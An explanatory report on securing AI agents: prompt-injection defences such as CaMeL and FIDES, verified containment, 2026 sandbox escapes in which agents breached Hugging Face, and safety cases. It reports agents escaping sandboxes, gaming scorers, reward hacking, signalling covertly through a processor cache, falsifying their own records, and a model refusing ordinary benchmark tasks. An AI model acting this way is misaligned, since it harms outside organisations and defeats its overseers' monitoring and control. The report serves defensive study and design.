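Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward another customer's file to an outside address. The planning model never reads the email, so the program has no forwarding step, and the quarantined model cannot add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Outside data can determine which branch of the program runs, if the planning model wrote more than one, but it cannot create a new branch.

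The attacker's hidden text could also cause the quarantined model to return a different customer's invoice number. The program would then run exactly as written and send that customer's details to Harlow, or to whoever had taken over Harlow's account. The label check in the last step prevents this, provided the record's label specifies who may read it. A fixed plan alone does not, so Claim A depends on the policy as well as the plan.

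### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. They adapted it so that a central agent delegates work to two to four specialist agents. They ran each model on 949 attacked tasks in each arrangement with security policies off, so the results measure only the protection that fixed plans provide.

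| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is very large for the two weakest defenders, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-5.5 the benchmark shows no benefit, because every attack failed even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show general resistance, since adaptive attackers in large-scale tests have succeeded against every frontier model tested. Even for attacks of the same kind, 949 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, by the 3/*n* rule. The reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is that its structure limits attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

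Putting CaMeL in every agent lowered the completion rate on 112 multi-step professional tasks from AssetOpsBench by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The average loss for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points. AssetOpsBench is a better guide to this loss than AgentDojo, where Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test.

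CaMeL fails some tasks because the planning model must write the whole program before seeing any data. It has to know the format of every tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add this information to the tool descriptions. Zhou and colleagues point out that the design also cannot express a task whose steps must depend on untrusted data, such as "do whatever this supplier's email asks". Most of the company's routine enquiries would fit the design, and if better planning models continue to reduce the number of failed tasks, protecting customer records may justify the remaining failures.

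The few attacks that still succeeded exposed a different problem. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the details to an outsider. The central agent treated the details as untrusted, but put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model read the summary as part of a trusted request and added a step to email the outsider.

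All the successful attacks on agents running CaMeL worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, if users can make a sufficiently wide range of requests, any hierarchy of two or more agents with one untrusted data source can lose control-flow integrity, even when each agent has it separately. To prevent this, they send instructions and data between agents through separate channels and have the interpreter refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded on any model, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this study, so the study is not an independent evaluation, though it reports a serious limit of the original design.

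### Using labels without a fixed plan

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, relies more heavily on labels and lets the planning model adapt as it works. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trustworthy and another for who may read it. If data with permitted readers *R*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub> and so on go into one output, the permitted readers of the output are those on every list:

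*R* = *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *R<sub>n</sub>*

FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context by storing it in named variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading. If planning requires information from the text, a quarantined model can supply it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker may still influence the answer but cannot insert a new instruction into it.

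FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo when it used suitable policies. Without the policy checks, practical attacks got through every planner tested, including FIDES. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1, a reasoning model. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that better tracking of data can recover some of the work that a cruder policy would block.

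### A proof that covers every action

CaMeL and FIDES depend on software outside the model, and this software may have faults. Moon and Varshney developed containment verification to prove that such software enforces a policy whatever the model does.

The proof replaces the model with an oracle, a procedure whose contents are left unspecified and which may return any action of the permitted types at any time. The software must obey the policy for every possible sequence of these actions. The proof therefore covers an honest model, a confused one and one under an attacker's control, and it does not depend on the model's training or capability.

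The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on each step, where *s* is the software's state before the step, *a* is the action the oracle requests, *e* is the resulting event, and *s*′ is the software's state afterwards. An event is what the software actually does, such as reading a file. If the software refuses the action, the event has no outside effect.

The theorem has two assumptions:

- A simplified description of the software obeys the policy for every sequence of actions.
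- The detailed description of the software starts in a state that matches the simplified one, and each of its steps matches a simplified step with the same action. Whenever the simplified step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

Whatever sequence of actions the oracle returns, the detailed run has a matching simplified run with the same actions, because the starting states match and, under the second assumption, each detailed step has a matching simplified step. By the first assumption, every step of the simplified run obeys the policy, so the matching detailed steps obey it too.

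This reasoning is short, and most of the work is in showing that actual software meets its assumptions. For the theorem to apply in the real world, every outside effect available to the agent must also pass through the interface that the proof describes. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity. The proof cannot establish this condition because it depends on the rest of the machine. They give the example of Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system that let a program gain extra privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade. They therefore recommend a sandbox beneath the verified software.

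Moon and Varshney verified the central loop of PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents. The verification covered four types of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only in its workspace, call only approved tools, and run for a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, accepted them. The final checks took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the software.

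This result applies to working software, but it is limited. The interface has only four types of action, and the guarantee would mean little if one of them were "run any command", since that permitted action could cause almost any harm. The proof also does not cover timing, simultaneous operations or hardware faults.

The experiment also showed that a correct proof can be useless. When the language model writing the specification could see the software's code and the standard template did not suit that software, the model sometimes left a template field empty. A rule about every item in an empty list is automatically true, so Dafny accepted the proof, and the researchers' three checks for poor specifications did not catch the problem. Someone who understands the policy still has to confirm that the theorem matches it.

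### What can be proved about the company assistant

Claim A fits this method well. The company could give the model three types of action: read an email, look up a record, and propose a message. Only the reference monitor could send anything, and the policy would be that an event may send message *m* to recipient *r* only if the pair (*m*, *r*) is on the list of approved messages. Only the approval screen could add to the list.

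If the oracle proposed sending every customer record to every address it can name, each proposal would wait on the approval screen until an employee approved that exact message and recipient. The guarantee depends on the trusted computing base, which now also includes the proof checker and the written policy, but not on the model. The fifth premise is false for claim A. The company still needs evidence that no other route out exists, but that evidence concerns ordinary software and network settings, which its engineers can inspect.

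The approval screen should show the message exactly as the mail gateway will send it, so that the employee does not have to trust the assistant's description. If the assistant answered all 2,000 outside emails a day and an employee spent thirty seconds approving each reply, approvals would take almost 17 hours of work a day. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation requests lead to fatigue. Labels could reduce the number of requests by letting replies with no customer data go out without approval, but the software that tracks the labels would then be part of the trusted computing base.

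An approval can also go out of date. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that a policy gate checks only the conditions its rules represent. Suppose an employee approves sending a file to a customer's accountant, and the customer dismisses the accountant a minute before the message leaves. The message and the recipient still match the approval. To prevent this, the rules must require that the accountant still has authority when the message is sent, and the system must keep that authority from changing during the send. The paper's prototype holds such conditions fixed until a database change takes effect. It prevented every error introduced in a suite of 28 test histories and added about 3 milliseconds to each change.

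Claim B (the contract summaries do not mislead staff) fails because an oracle that can return any text can return a false summary. To rule this out, the software would need a trusted check that rejects misleading summaries, and nobody can write one.

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem goes beyond the limits of present tools, because neither the correctness nor the usefulness of an answer can be defined algorithmically in a general-purpose AI system. For example, if a user asks what their next meeting is, "the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless. Their framework can describe security precisely only by assuming that someone has supplied a test of whether an answer is helpful and harmless.

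Narrower claims about content can sometimes be guaranteed. A program can enforce the termination-date requirement by comparing each summary with a database of contract dates. Zhou and colleagues also describe RobustRAG, which has a model answer separately from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers, so that a limited number of corrupted passages provably cannot change the result. This guarantee covers only tampering, and the answer may still be wrong when no passage is corrupted. The method also would not help much with a summary of a single contract.

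### Where policy enforcement runs out

The rule for claim A is easy to write because "approve" and "send" are definite events. Most of what companies want from an agent is vaguer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of "do not share sensitive data", where what counts as sensitive depends on the context. One goal in the paper is software that translates such instructions into formal rules that match the original instructions on every decision the system might face. According to the paper, nobody can check this match directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. Existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model and do not validate the result.

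Permissions are harder to set for agents than for phone apps. An app does a fixed job, so its developer can decide once which permissions it needs. An agent gets a new job with every request, and the permissions it needs may change partway through the job. A company can therefore write firm rules against a few serious outcomes more easily than rules that give each task only the permissions it needs.

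Labels are also hard to use with a language model, because it mixes everything it reads and no reliable method can tell which inputs affected which words of its output. It is therefore safest to assume that every input affected every word. If the assistant reads three customers' records in one session, and each customer may see only their own, no customer is on all three lists of permitted readers, so the next reply can't go to any of them. As the assistant read more records over a morning, the labels would come to block almost all of its output.

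The company could start a fresh session for each email, which keeps the labels separate but prevents the assistant from using what it learned earlier. It could also let a trusted program or an employee release particular data. The paper suggests researching how to measure each input's influence on an output, but an estimate of influence would not support as firm a guarantee as a complete label.

Even a well-written policy permits some harm. If the assistant may update suppliers' payment details, an attacker who writes a convincing email about a new bank account can redirect a payment without the assistant doing anything forbidden. Fixed plans do not prevent this, because the attacker has changed the data used in a permitted step. A limit on the amount or a telephone call to the supplier would reduce the damage, but someone has to foresee the problem to require these checks.

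A second language model could judge the cases that rules cannot, but according to the paper, this would put a component with no precise specification into the trusted computing base. If the second model can approve actions, the guarantee again depends on an opaque component. If it can only block them, the guarantee still holds as long as the reference monitor works correctly, because removing actions from the permitted set cannot make a forbidden action possible. The company could therefore add a language model that stops suspicious messages before they reach the approval screen. The model would sometimes block legitimate replies, but claim A would hold however badly it performed.

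A capable model may also attack the trusted parts, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a shared package service to get around network restrictions before the Hugging Face breach. The paper attributes this to incomplete mediation and other failures to apply its principles, not to a flaw in the principles. That defence is fair, but it means any guarantee depends on how thoroughly the designers searched for overlooked routes around the controls.

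### Who can build these guarantees

Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, a customer can deploy 20 without the provider's cooperation. These include CaMeL and three other designs that enforce separation outside the model. The company in the example could build its protection for claim A around a rented model without seeing the weights or asking the provider's permission, but it would need capable engineers. A company that bought the assistant as a finished product would depend on the seller to build the protection.

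The remaining 30 defences require changes to the model or the systems that run it, so only the provider can supply them. They include confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data and programs in a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read. Before sending anything confidential, a customer can use remote attestation to confirm that the expected code is running in such an area, on genuine hardware with known firmware and security updates (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026, *When Agents Handle Secrets*).

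Customers have reason to want this. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit by Gao and colleagues of commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024. At 11 of 31 access points, the pattern of outputs differed from that of the weights Meta had released. If a provider quietly substitutes a different model, a company learns little about the replacement from the 300,000 test emails it ran through the original. Attestation could show that the tested model is still in use, if the provider allows the check. The protection slows most queries by less than 7 per cent on Nvidia's Hopper chips, so speed is not the main obstacle.

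Attestation can confirm which model is running but not how it will behave. A loan model with a backdoor would pass the check, because it is the model the supplier meant to run. In 2025, researchers showed that a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without any action by the user. Attestation would not have prevented that attack, which worked on the genuine product.

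Attestation is more useful for the reference monitor. If the company runs its monitor on a rented server, someone who controls the server might alter the monitor, and attestation could reveal the change. Engineers who know which code is running can work out from it what the monitor will do with an unapproved message. The protection does not extend automatically to other components, as Forough and colleagues note, so the company would also have to secure the approval screen and the mail gateway.

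## How containment failed in 2026

A guarantee enforced outside the model holds only if the agent has no other route out. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their agents had reached the internet from systems the companies believed were closed. In the worst cases, the agents broke into other organisations' computers.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. Its monitoring of written reasoning concentrated on employees' coding agents, not on research tests like these. The sandbox therefore had to provide most of the protection.

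OpenAI supplied the agents with software packages through a service on its own network, so that no agent had to contact a public site. Many agents shared this service and the same login details. They could also leave messages there for one another, and previously unknown flaws let them reach the internet through it, although OpenAI had assumed that they could only fetch packages. Mediation was incomplete because the system had a route to the outside that its network controls did not block.

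One component had therefore undermined two protections, the agents' separation from each other and their separation from the internet. Once outside, the agents found login details that people had left exposed online. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI's offices with one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few in every hundred took part. A smaller trial could easily have missed the behaviour, especially because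 agents built on one another's discoveries.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to produce answers that would pass, but they expected the scorer to check their method. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

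OpenAI gives a simpler motive, saying the agents were trying to find solutions online. METR's account is more specific and draws on about 1,300 transcripts as well as the messages. But its researchers had only six days on site and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the material. In both accounts, no outsider had manipulated the agents being tested. The sandbox had to contain those agents, and OpenAI had chosen the tests because the models might be good at breaking into systems.

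The leak also affected the main model's behavior. OpenAI had trained it while the message board and a route to the internet were already available. In some training tasks, the model earned a reward after exploiting parts of its environment it was not supposed to use, and such attempts became more frequent during one training run. The weak sandbox probably made the model more likely to look for the next leak, so containment and alignment were not independent layers. The usual calculation for layered protection misses this effect because it counts a leak as only one missed attack.

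### Warnings before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble, and OpenAI's own report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
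| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cyber test that was misusing the package service | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared login details from new work and blocked the known flaws |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and, the next day, linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

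The repair of 5 and 6 July fixed the flaw, but OpenAI still assumed that agents could safely share the package service. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and within two days agents had used a different flaw to reach the internet again. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the service from that research environment, required virtual machines for all work there and initially blocked all outgoing connections. By 25 July it had stopped training and running the main model involved.

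Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Dubach, summarising the company's timeline, reports that the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and that it cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

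### Open connections and a gap in the filter

Anthropic's models did not have to escape containment, because their test machines were already connected to the live internet. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* attributes the connection to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner and reports that the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the faulty tests dated back to April.

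The false assumption was about a network connection, which engineers can check without knowing anything about the model. Trying to reach an outside address from one of the test machines would probably have exposed the error. The case is weaker evidence of the models' intentions, because a model may not have meant to harm anyone if it attacked a real company after being told that everything was simulated. In October Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

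AISI deliberately used an open setting for its 122 runs in July 2026, so no barrier failed. Such runs measure what models do when they have the opportunity, so they can show that a model needs containment but not whether a particular sandbox would contain it.

OpenAI's containment failed again on 20 September, after the company had begun to strengthen its research systems. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described network controls designed so that one compromised service could not by itself give a model unauthorised internet access. But a single misconfiguration gave a research model limited access. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, a service for looking up internet addresses was forwarding queries externally, and the model used it to ask a public chatbot questions.

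Monitoring caught this quickly, but the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff took about two and a half hours to cancel it by hand. OpenAI added blocks in two layers, restricted the service to approved addresses and types of query, and decided not to resume training that model.

### How long detection and notification took

OpenAI took nine days to detect the July incident and 15 minutes to detect the September one, a large improvement even though the September incident was much simpler. Stopping the agents in September still took two and a half hours, which is slow given how quickly the July agents gained access. They went from running code on one Hugging Face server to high-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

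OpenAI's August rules set a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Under two newer measures reported by 日本時事新聞, work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and a research model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order. That limit doesn't include the time it takes someone to give the order. The September run was also supposed to stop automatically, so a record of regular tests of the stopping mechanism would be better evidence that it works than its design.

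Victims may wait much longer to hear what happened. The TechRadar article, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives three examples:

- OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system.
- Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.
- Anthropic took 72 days to discover that a model had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

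These figures are second-hand and less firm than the July dates, which come from OpenAI's own report. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. If the figures are right, 84 days had already passed, so Australian investigators would have had six days to save the earliest records, and the companies that Gemini breached might have had none.

Nobody can yet calculate a failure rate from the published incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. The TechRadar article gives its author's own tally of over 80 unauthorised actions during training or testing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* says OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations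 of unauthorised activity by its agents. These counts measure different things, include only the cases that someone found, and come without the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

### OpenAI's rebuilt environment

OpenAI paused its frontier training after the September incident and resumed it on 1 October. Models now train without access to the live internet, so they practise browsing in what OpenAI calls an offline world, made of saved and indexed web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents still have browsers and tools for writing code, but may communicate only with authorised agents.

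Sandboxes limit what a model may do, and virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer. OpenAI has also put network and cloud perimeters around the whole cluster of machines that cut it off from the internet. The August report also promised two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, and measures to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. If the layers really are separate, a flaw like the one in the package service should no longer be enough to break containment.

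The separation is incomplete because OpenAI needs some outside connections to run and monitor the experiments, and these connections are therefore part of the trusted computing base. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks complete physical separation would require research teams at data centres around the world and doubts that the extra security would justify the cost, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring also requires computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models.

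The main published evidence of the new environment's strength comes from OpenAI's own red teaming. During the September pause, the company ran teams of agents on its models with the strongest cyber skills and gave them the code and configuration details of isolated copies of its systems. This was a demanding test because a real agent would start with less information. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in its summary that the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

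That claim does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit or that the monitors would have noticed. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI's October post on the exercise, has a section headed "Finding novel paths to the internet". The summary also doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the agents' success rate from it.

The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and a way to signal to one another through a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. OpenAI fixed flaws in several virtual machines. For the hidden signalling, Engadget mentions new checks in the monitoring system but no barrier to prevent it. The separation between agents may therefore depend partly on a monitor detecting the signalling, which is weaker protection than blocking the connection.

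Outside reviewers have examined part of OpenAI's monitoring, but not the rebuilt environment. In a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They published only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from it.

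OpenAI also claims that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Replaying a known incident is a fairly easy test, because the developers already know what the monitor has to find. The September detection is better evidence, since the monitor flagged a new incident as it happened. But it is only one case, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many others the monitor missed.

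The transcripts that monitors read may also be unreliable. During the July tests, agents looked for ways to falsify their own records, and METR found some successful small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings may be correct if METR counted commands that were logged accurately but didn't do what they appeared to do. Such commands could still mislead a monitor, so records kept by the systems an agent acts on would be a useful check.

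### Whether capable models can be contained

One reading of these events is that sufficiently capable models will find a flaw in any large trusted computing base. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The record partly supports this view. Agents got past the package service, then past the repaired version, and in September a model found a gap that remained after weeks of further work. During the pause that followed, agents red-teaming the strengthened systems also found ways out of virtual machines.

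A large trusted base also contains software that its owners rarely think about. The red team found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it created a vulnerability, but they had not yet released a new version, so a company that installed every official update would still have had the flaw.

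The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports the other reading, that OpenAI had failed to apply principles security engineers already knew. The paper requires every interface a model can reach to withstand deliberate attack, and it recommends small, single-purpose trusted components. OpenAI instead put a large general-purpose product on the boundary, shared it among agents that were supposed to be isolated, and let it connect to the outside.

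The second reading explains the July breach better. The flaws in the package service were new, but the agents could have done much less with them if each had used its own copy of the service with no outside connection. Anthropic's open connection and OpenAI's forwarded queries were configuration errors and did not require a model to defeat a well-designed barrier. However, a capable model finds such errors faster and tries more of them than an ordinary program would.

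The red team's results are harder to explain as neglect, because virtual machines are a standard way to apply the isolation principle and the agents still escaped from some of them. But the first reading applies to systems with large trusted bases, and the position paper argues for small ones. The remaining disagreement is over how small the trusted base can be while the system stays useful. An environment for training frontier models needs software packages, code execution and thousands of machines, so its trusted base will probably stay large. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, quoted in the article that reports Adler's doubts, thinks sandboxing is harder than the public supposes but still tractable.

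OpenAI could help settle the question by keeping one copy of the environment unchanged and having each new generation of models red-team it with the same amount of computing power. If stronger models kept finding routes that earlier ones missed, a successful containment test would support claims only about models no more capable than those used in the test. If they stopped finding new routes, that would be some evidence that careful engineering can keep up with more capable models.

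The company assistant has a much smaller boundary to defend. Under claim A (no customer record leaves without an employee's approval), the model needs only a few types of action and does not need to install software. Every day, the company could run a program in the assistant's sandbox that tries to reach outside addresses and raises an alarm if any attempt succeeds. The company should also look for anything that separate sessions share. Starting a fresh session for each email keeps customers' records apart only if the model cannot leave notes where a later session will read them.

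## Safety cases and the doubt they leave

By this stage the company could have a proof about the program that sends its messages, a daily check of the sandbox and the results of 300,000 test emails. A safety case combines this evidence into one argument for claim A (no customer record leaves without an employee's approval), because no single piece is enough to support the claim. Writing out the argument shows how much of the remaining doubt comes from the model and how much from the ordinary software and networks around it.

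### How a safety case combines evidence

Every safety case has a top claim about a system in a stated use. The author splits this claim into smaller ones and explains why it must hold if they all do. The author keeps splitting until each claim is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a proof or a test report. A careful author also lists defeaters, reasons a step might fail even though the evidence is genuine. If the evidence is a set of passed tests, an obvious defeater is that the tests did not resemble real use.

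According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including aviation, adopted them. The paper cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing the argument as a diagram. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. That paper doesn't cover companies that build products on someone else's model, but the method works for them too.

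A proof can support a claim that a program never does something, a fair sample of tests can support an upper limit on a failure rate, and a clean interpretability audit is evidence that a hidden fault is less likely. These kinds of evidence cannot be averaged, because if a safety case's top claim depends on three smaller claims all being true, excellent evidence for two of them does not make up for weak evidence for the third.

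A safety case can easily leave out the argument connecting its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues found that a template by researchers at AISI links evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The missing argument is the difficult part, because it requires explaining why a model that failed the chosen capability tests would also fail with different prompts or better tools.

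### A safety case for claim A

The company first has to state the conditions. Suppose the assistant can only read an email, look up a record and propose a message. The attacker is an outsider who knows the design and can send any number of emails, but has no employee's login and no access to the company's machines. The top claim is that during the next year no customer record will leave through the assistant unless an employee has approved the message containing it for that recipient.

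A record can leave through the reference monitor (the trusted program that sends approved messages) or by some other route. The top claim therefore holds if the three claims in this table are true.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor sends a message only if that exact message and recipient are on the approved list | A machine-checked proof that allows the model to request anything; a check that the running program is the one in the proof | The formal policy differs from the rule the company intended; the proof checker has a fault |
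| Only an employee can add to the list, after seeing the message exactly as it will go out | Code inspection; tests with hidden text, attachments and very long messages | The screen leaves out part of a message; another program can write to the list |
| No other route out exists | A review of network settings; daily attempts to reach outside addresses; red teaming by people who have the design documents | Someone forgot a service that connects to the outside; the sandbox has an unknown flaw |

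None of this evidence concerns how well the model resists attacks. The company can leave out its 300,000 test emails and any interpretability findings, although both might help it decide whether the assistant is worth using. The model matters only to the last row, because a capable model might find a flaw in the sandbox that the red team missed.

A reviewer who worries that employees approve messages without reading them should object to the top claim, which requires only approval, and ask the company for a stronger one.

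Most of the doubt concerns the last row. A daily check that only tries to open web pages could miss other ways out, such as the address lookup service that OpenAI's model used in September. The company's program should therefore also try address lookups and anything else that sends data out.

### How doubt about assumptions limits the result

Let *F* be the event that a record leaves without approval during the year, and *W* the event that the argument is wrong somewhere, for example because another route exists. Either the argument is right and a record leaves anyway, or the argument is wrong and a record leaves. Adding the two probabilities gives

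P(*F*) = P(*F* and not *W*) + P(*F* and *W*) ≤ P(*F*, given not *W*) + P(*W*)

The chance of failure is therefore at most the chance of failure if the argument is right, plus the chance that the argument is wrong. If the proof is flawless and the other two claims are true, a leak is impossible, so the first term is zero. But if the company thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that some route bypasses the monitor, it cannot claim a limit below 2 per cent, even with a more thorough proof about the monitor.

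The chance that at least one of several claims is false is no more than the sum of the doubts about each. If the company has a doubt of 0.5 per cent about each of the first two claims in the table and 2 per cent about the last, that chance is at most 3 per cent. This limit holds even if the doubts are related, so the company does not have to assume independence, as it would if it multiplied the miss rates of several filters.

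The 2 per cent is an upper limit on the chance of a leak, because a forgotten route does no harm until someone uses it. If the company could show that attackers would find an existing route in only half of all years, the contribution would fall to 1 per cent. Evidence for such a figure is hard to get, and OpenAI's agents found new routes within two days of a repair.

It also differs from a failure rate per email, because a route either exists or does not. A long run of ordinary mail without a leak is weak evidence of whether one exists.

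A better way to reduce the doubt is to search for routes. If a red team would find an existing route nine times in ten, then by the formula for a clean audit, a search that finds nothing reduces a doubt of 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Repeating the same search would help less if the team does not know how to look for the kinds of route that remain.

The 2 per cent is the weakest number in the calculation, since it is normally somebody's judgement. The company could compare it with a record of earlier reviews. Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that a method will succeed again after *n* successes and no failures at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By that rule, the company would need 48 similar reviews that missed nothing to expect the next one to be right with 98 per cent probability. Few companies have such a record. OpenAI's 2026 record would support a much larger doubt about its own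 training systems, since agents repeatedly got out of them. The assistant's boundary is far smaller, which is a reason for a lower figure but does not establish how much lower.

### The same form applied to claim B

For claim B (the contract summaries do not mislead staff), the company would first have to define "mislead". It might count any summary that gives a trained reader a wrong idea of a date, a price or an obligation, and tolerate one such summary in a hundred. It could then split the top claim as before:

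- The model reports the terms of ordinary contracts correctly.
- It has no hidden habit of leaving terms out.
- A second model catches most of the errors that remain.

The evidence for correct reporting comes from staff comparing a random sample of summaries with the contracts. If they check 300 and find none misleading, the 3/*n* rule supports an upper limit of 1 per cent on the rate of misleading summaries.

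The company could ask for an audit of the model to look for a hidden habit. The auditors might read the model's answers or its activations, but either way they can tell how far to trust their method only from earlier cases where someone already knew the fault. The second model's catch rate also has to be measured on summaries in which people have found the errors.

So every branch depends on what the models did on a sample of inputs, and one defeater can undermine them all. Next year's contracts may differ from the sample, or the supplier may update the model. A business partner who drafts a contract might word a clause so that the summary misses it. The proof about the monitor in the case for claim A would still hold with an unexpected contract or a new model. Splitting claim B into smaller claims makes the diagram larger without adding a kind of evidence that remains valid after such changes.

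Doubt limits the assurance here as well. Suppose the true rate of misleading summaries is 1 per cent on contracts like those in the sample, and the company sees a 10 per cent chance that next year's contracts will be different. The lowest upper limit it can then put on the chance that a summary next year is misleading is 11 per cent. It can lower that limit by checking new summaries throughout the year.

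### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

The model's developers face a harder version of the problem, because they must argue for the safety of a system that changes during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and a grader's scores determine how the model's weights change.

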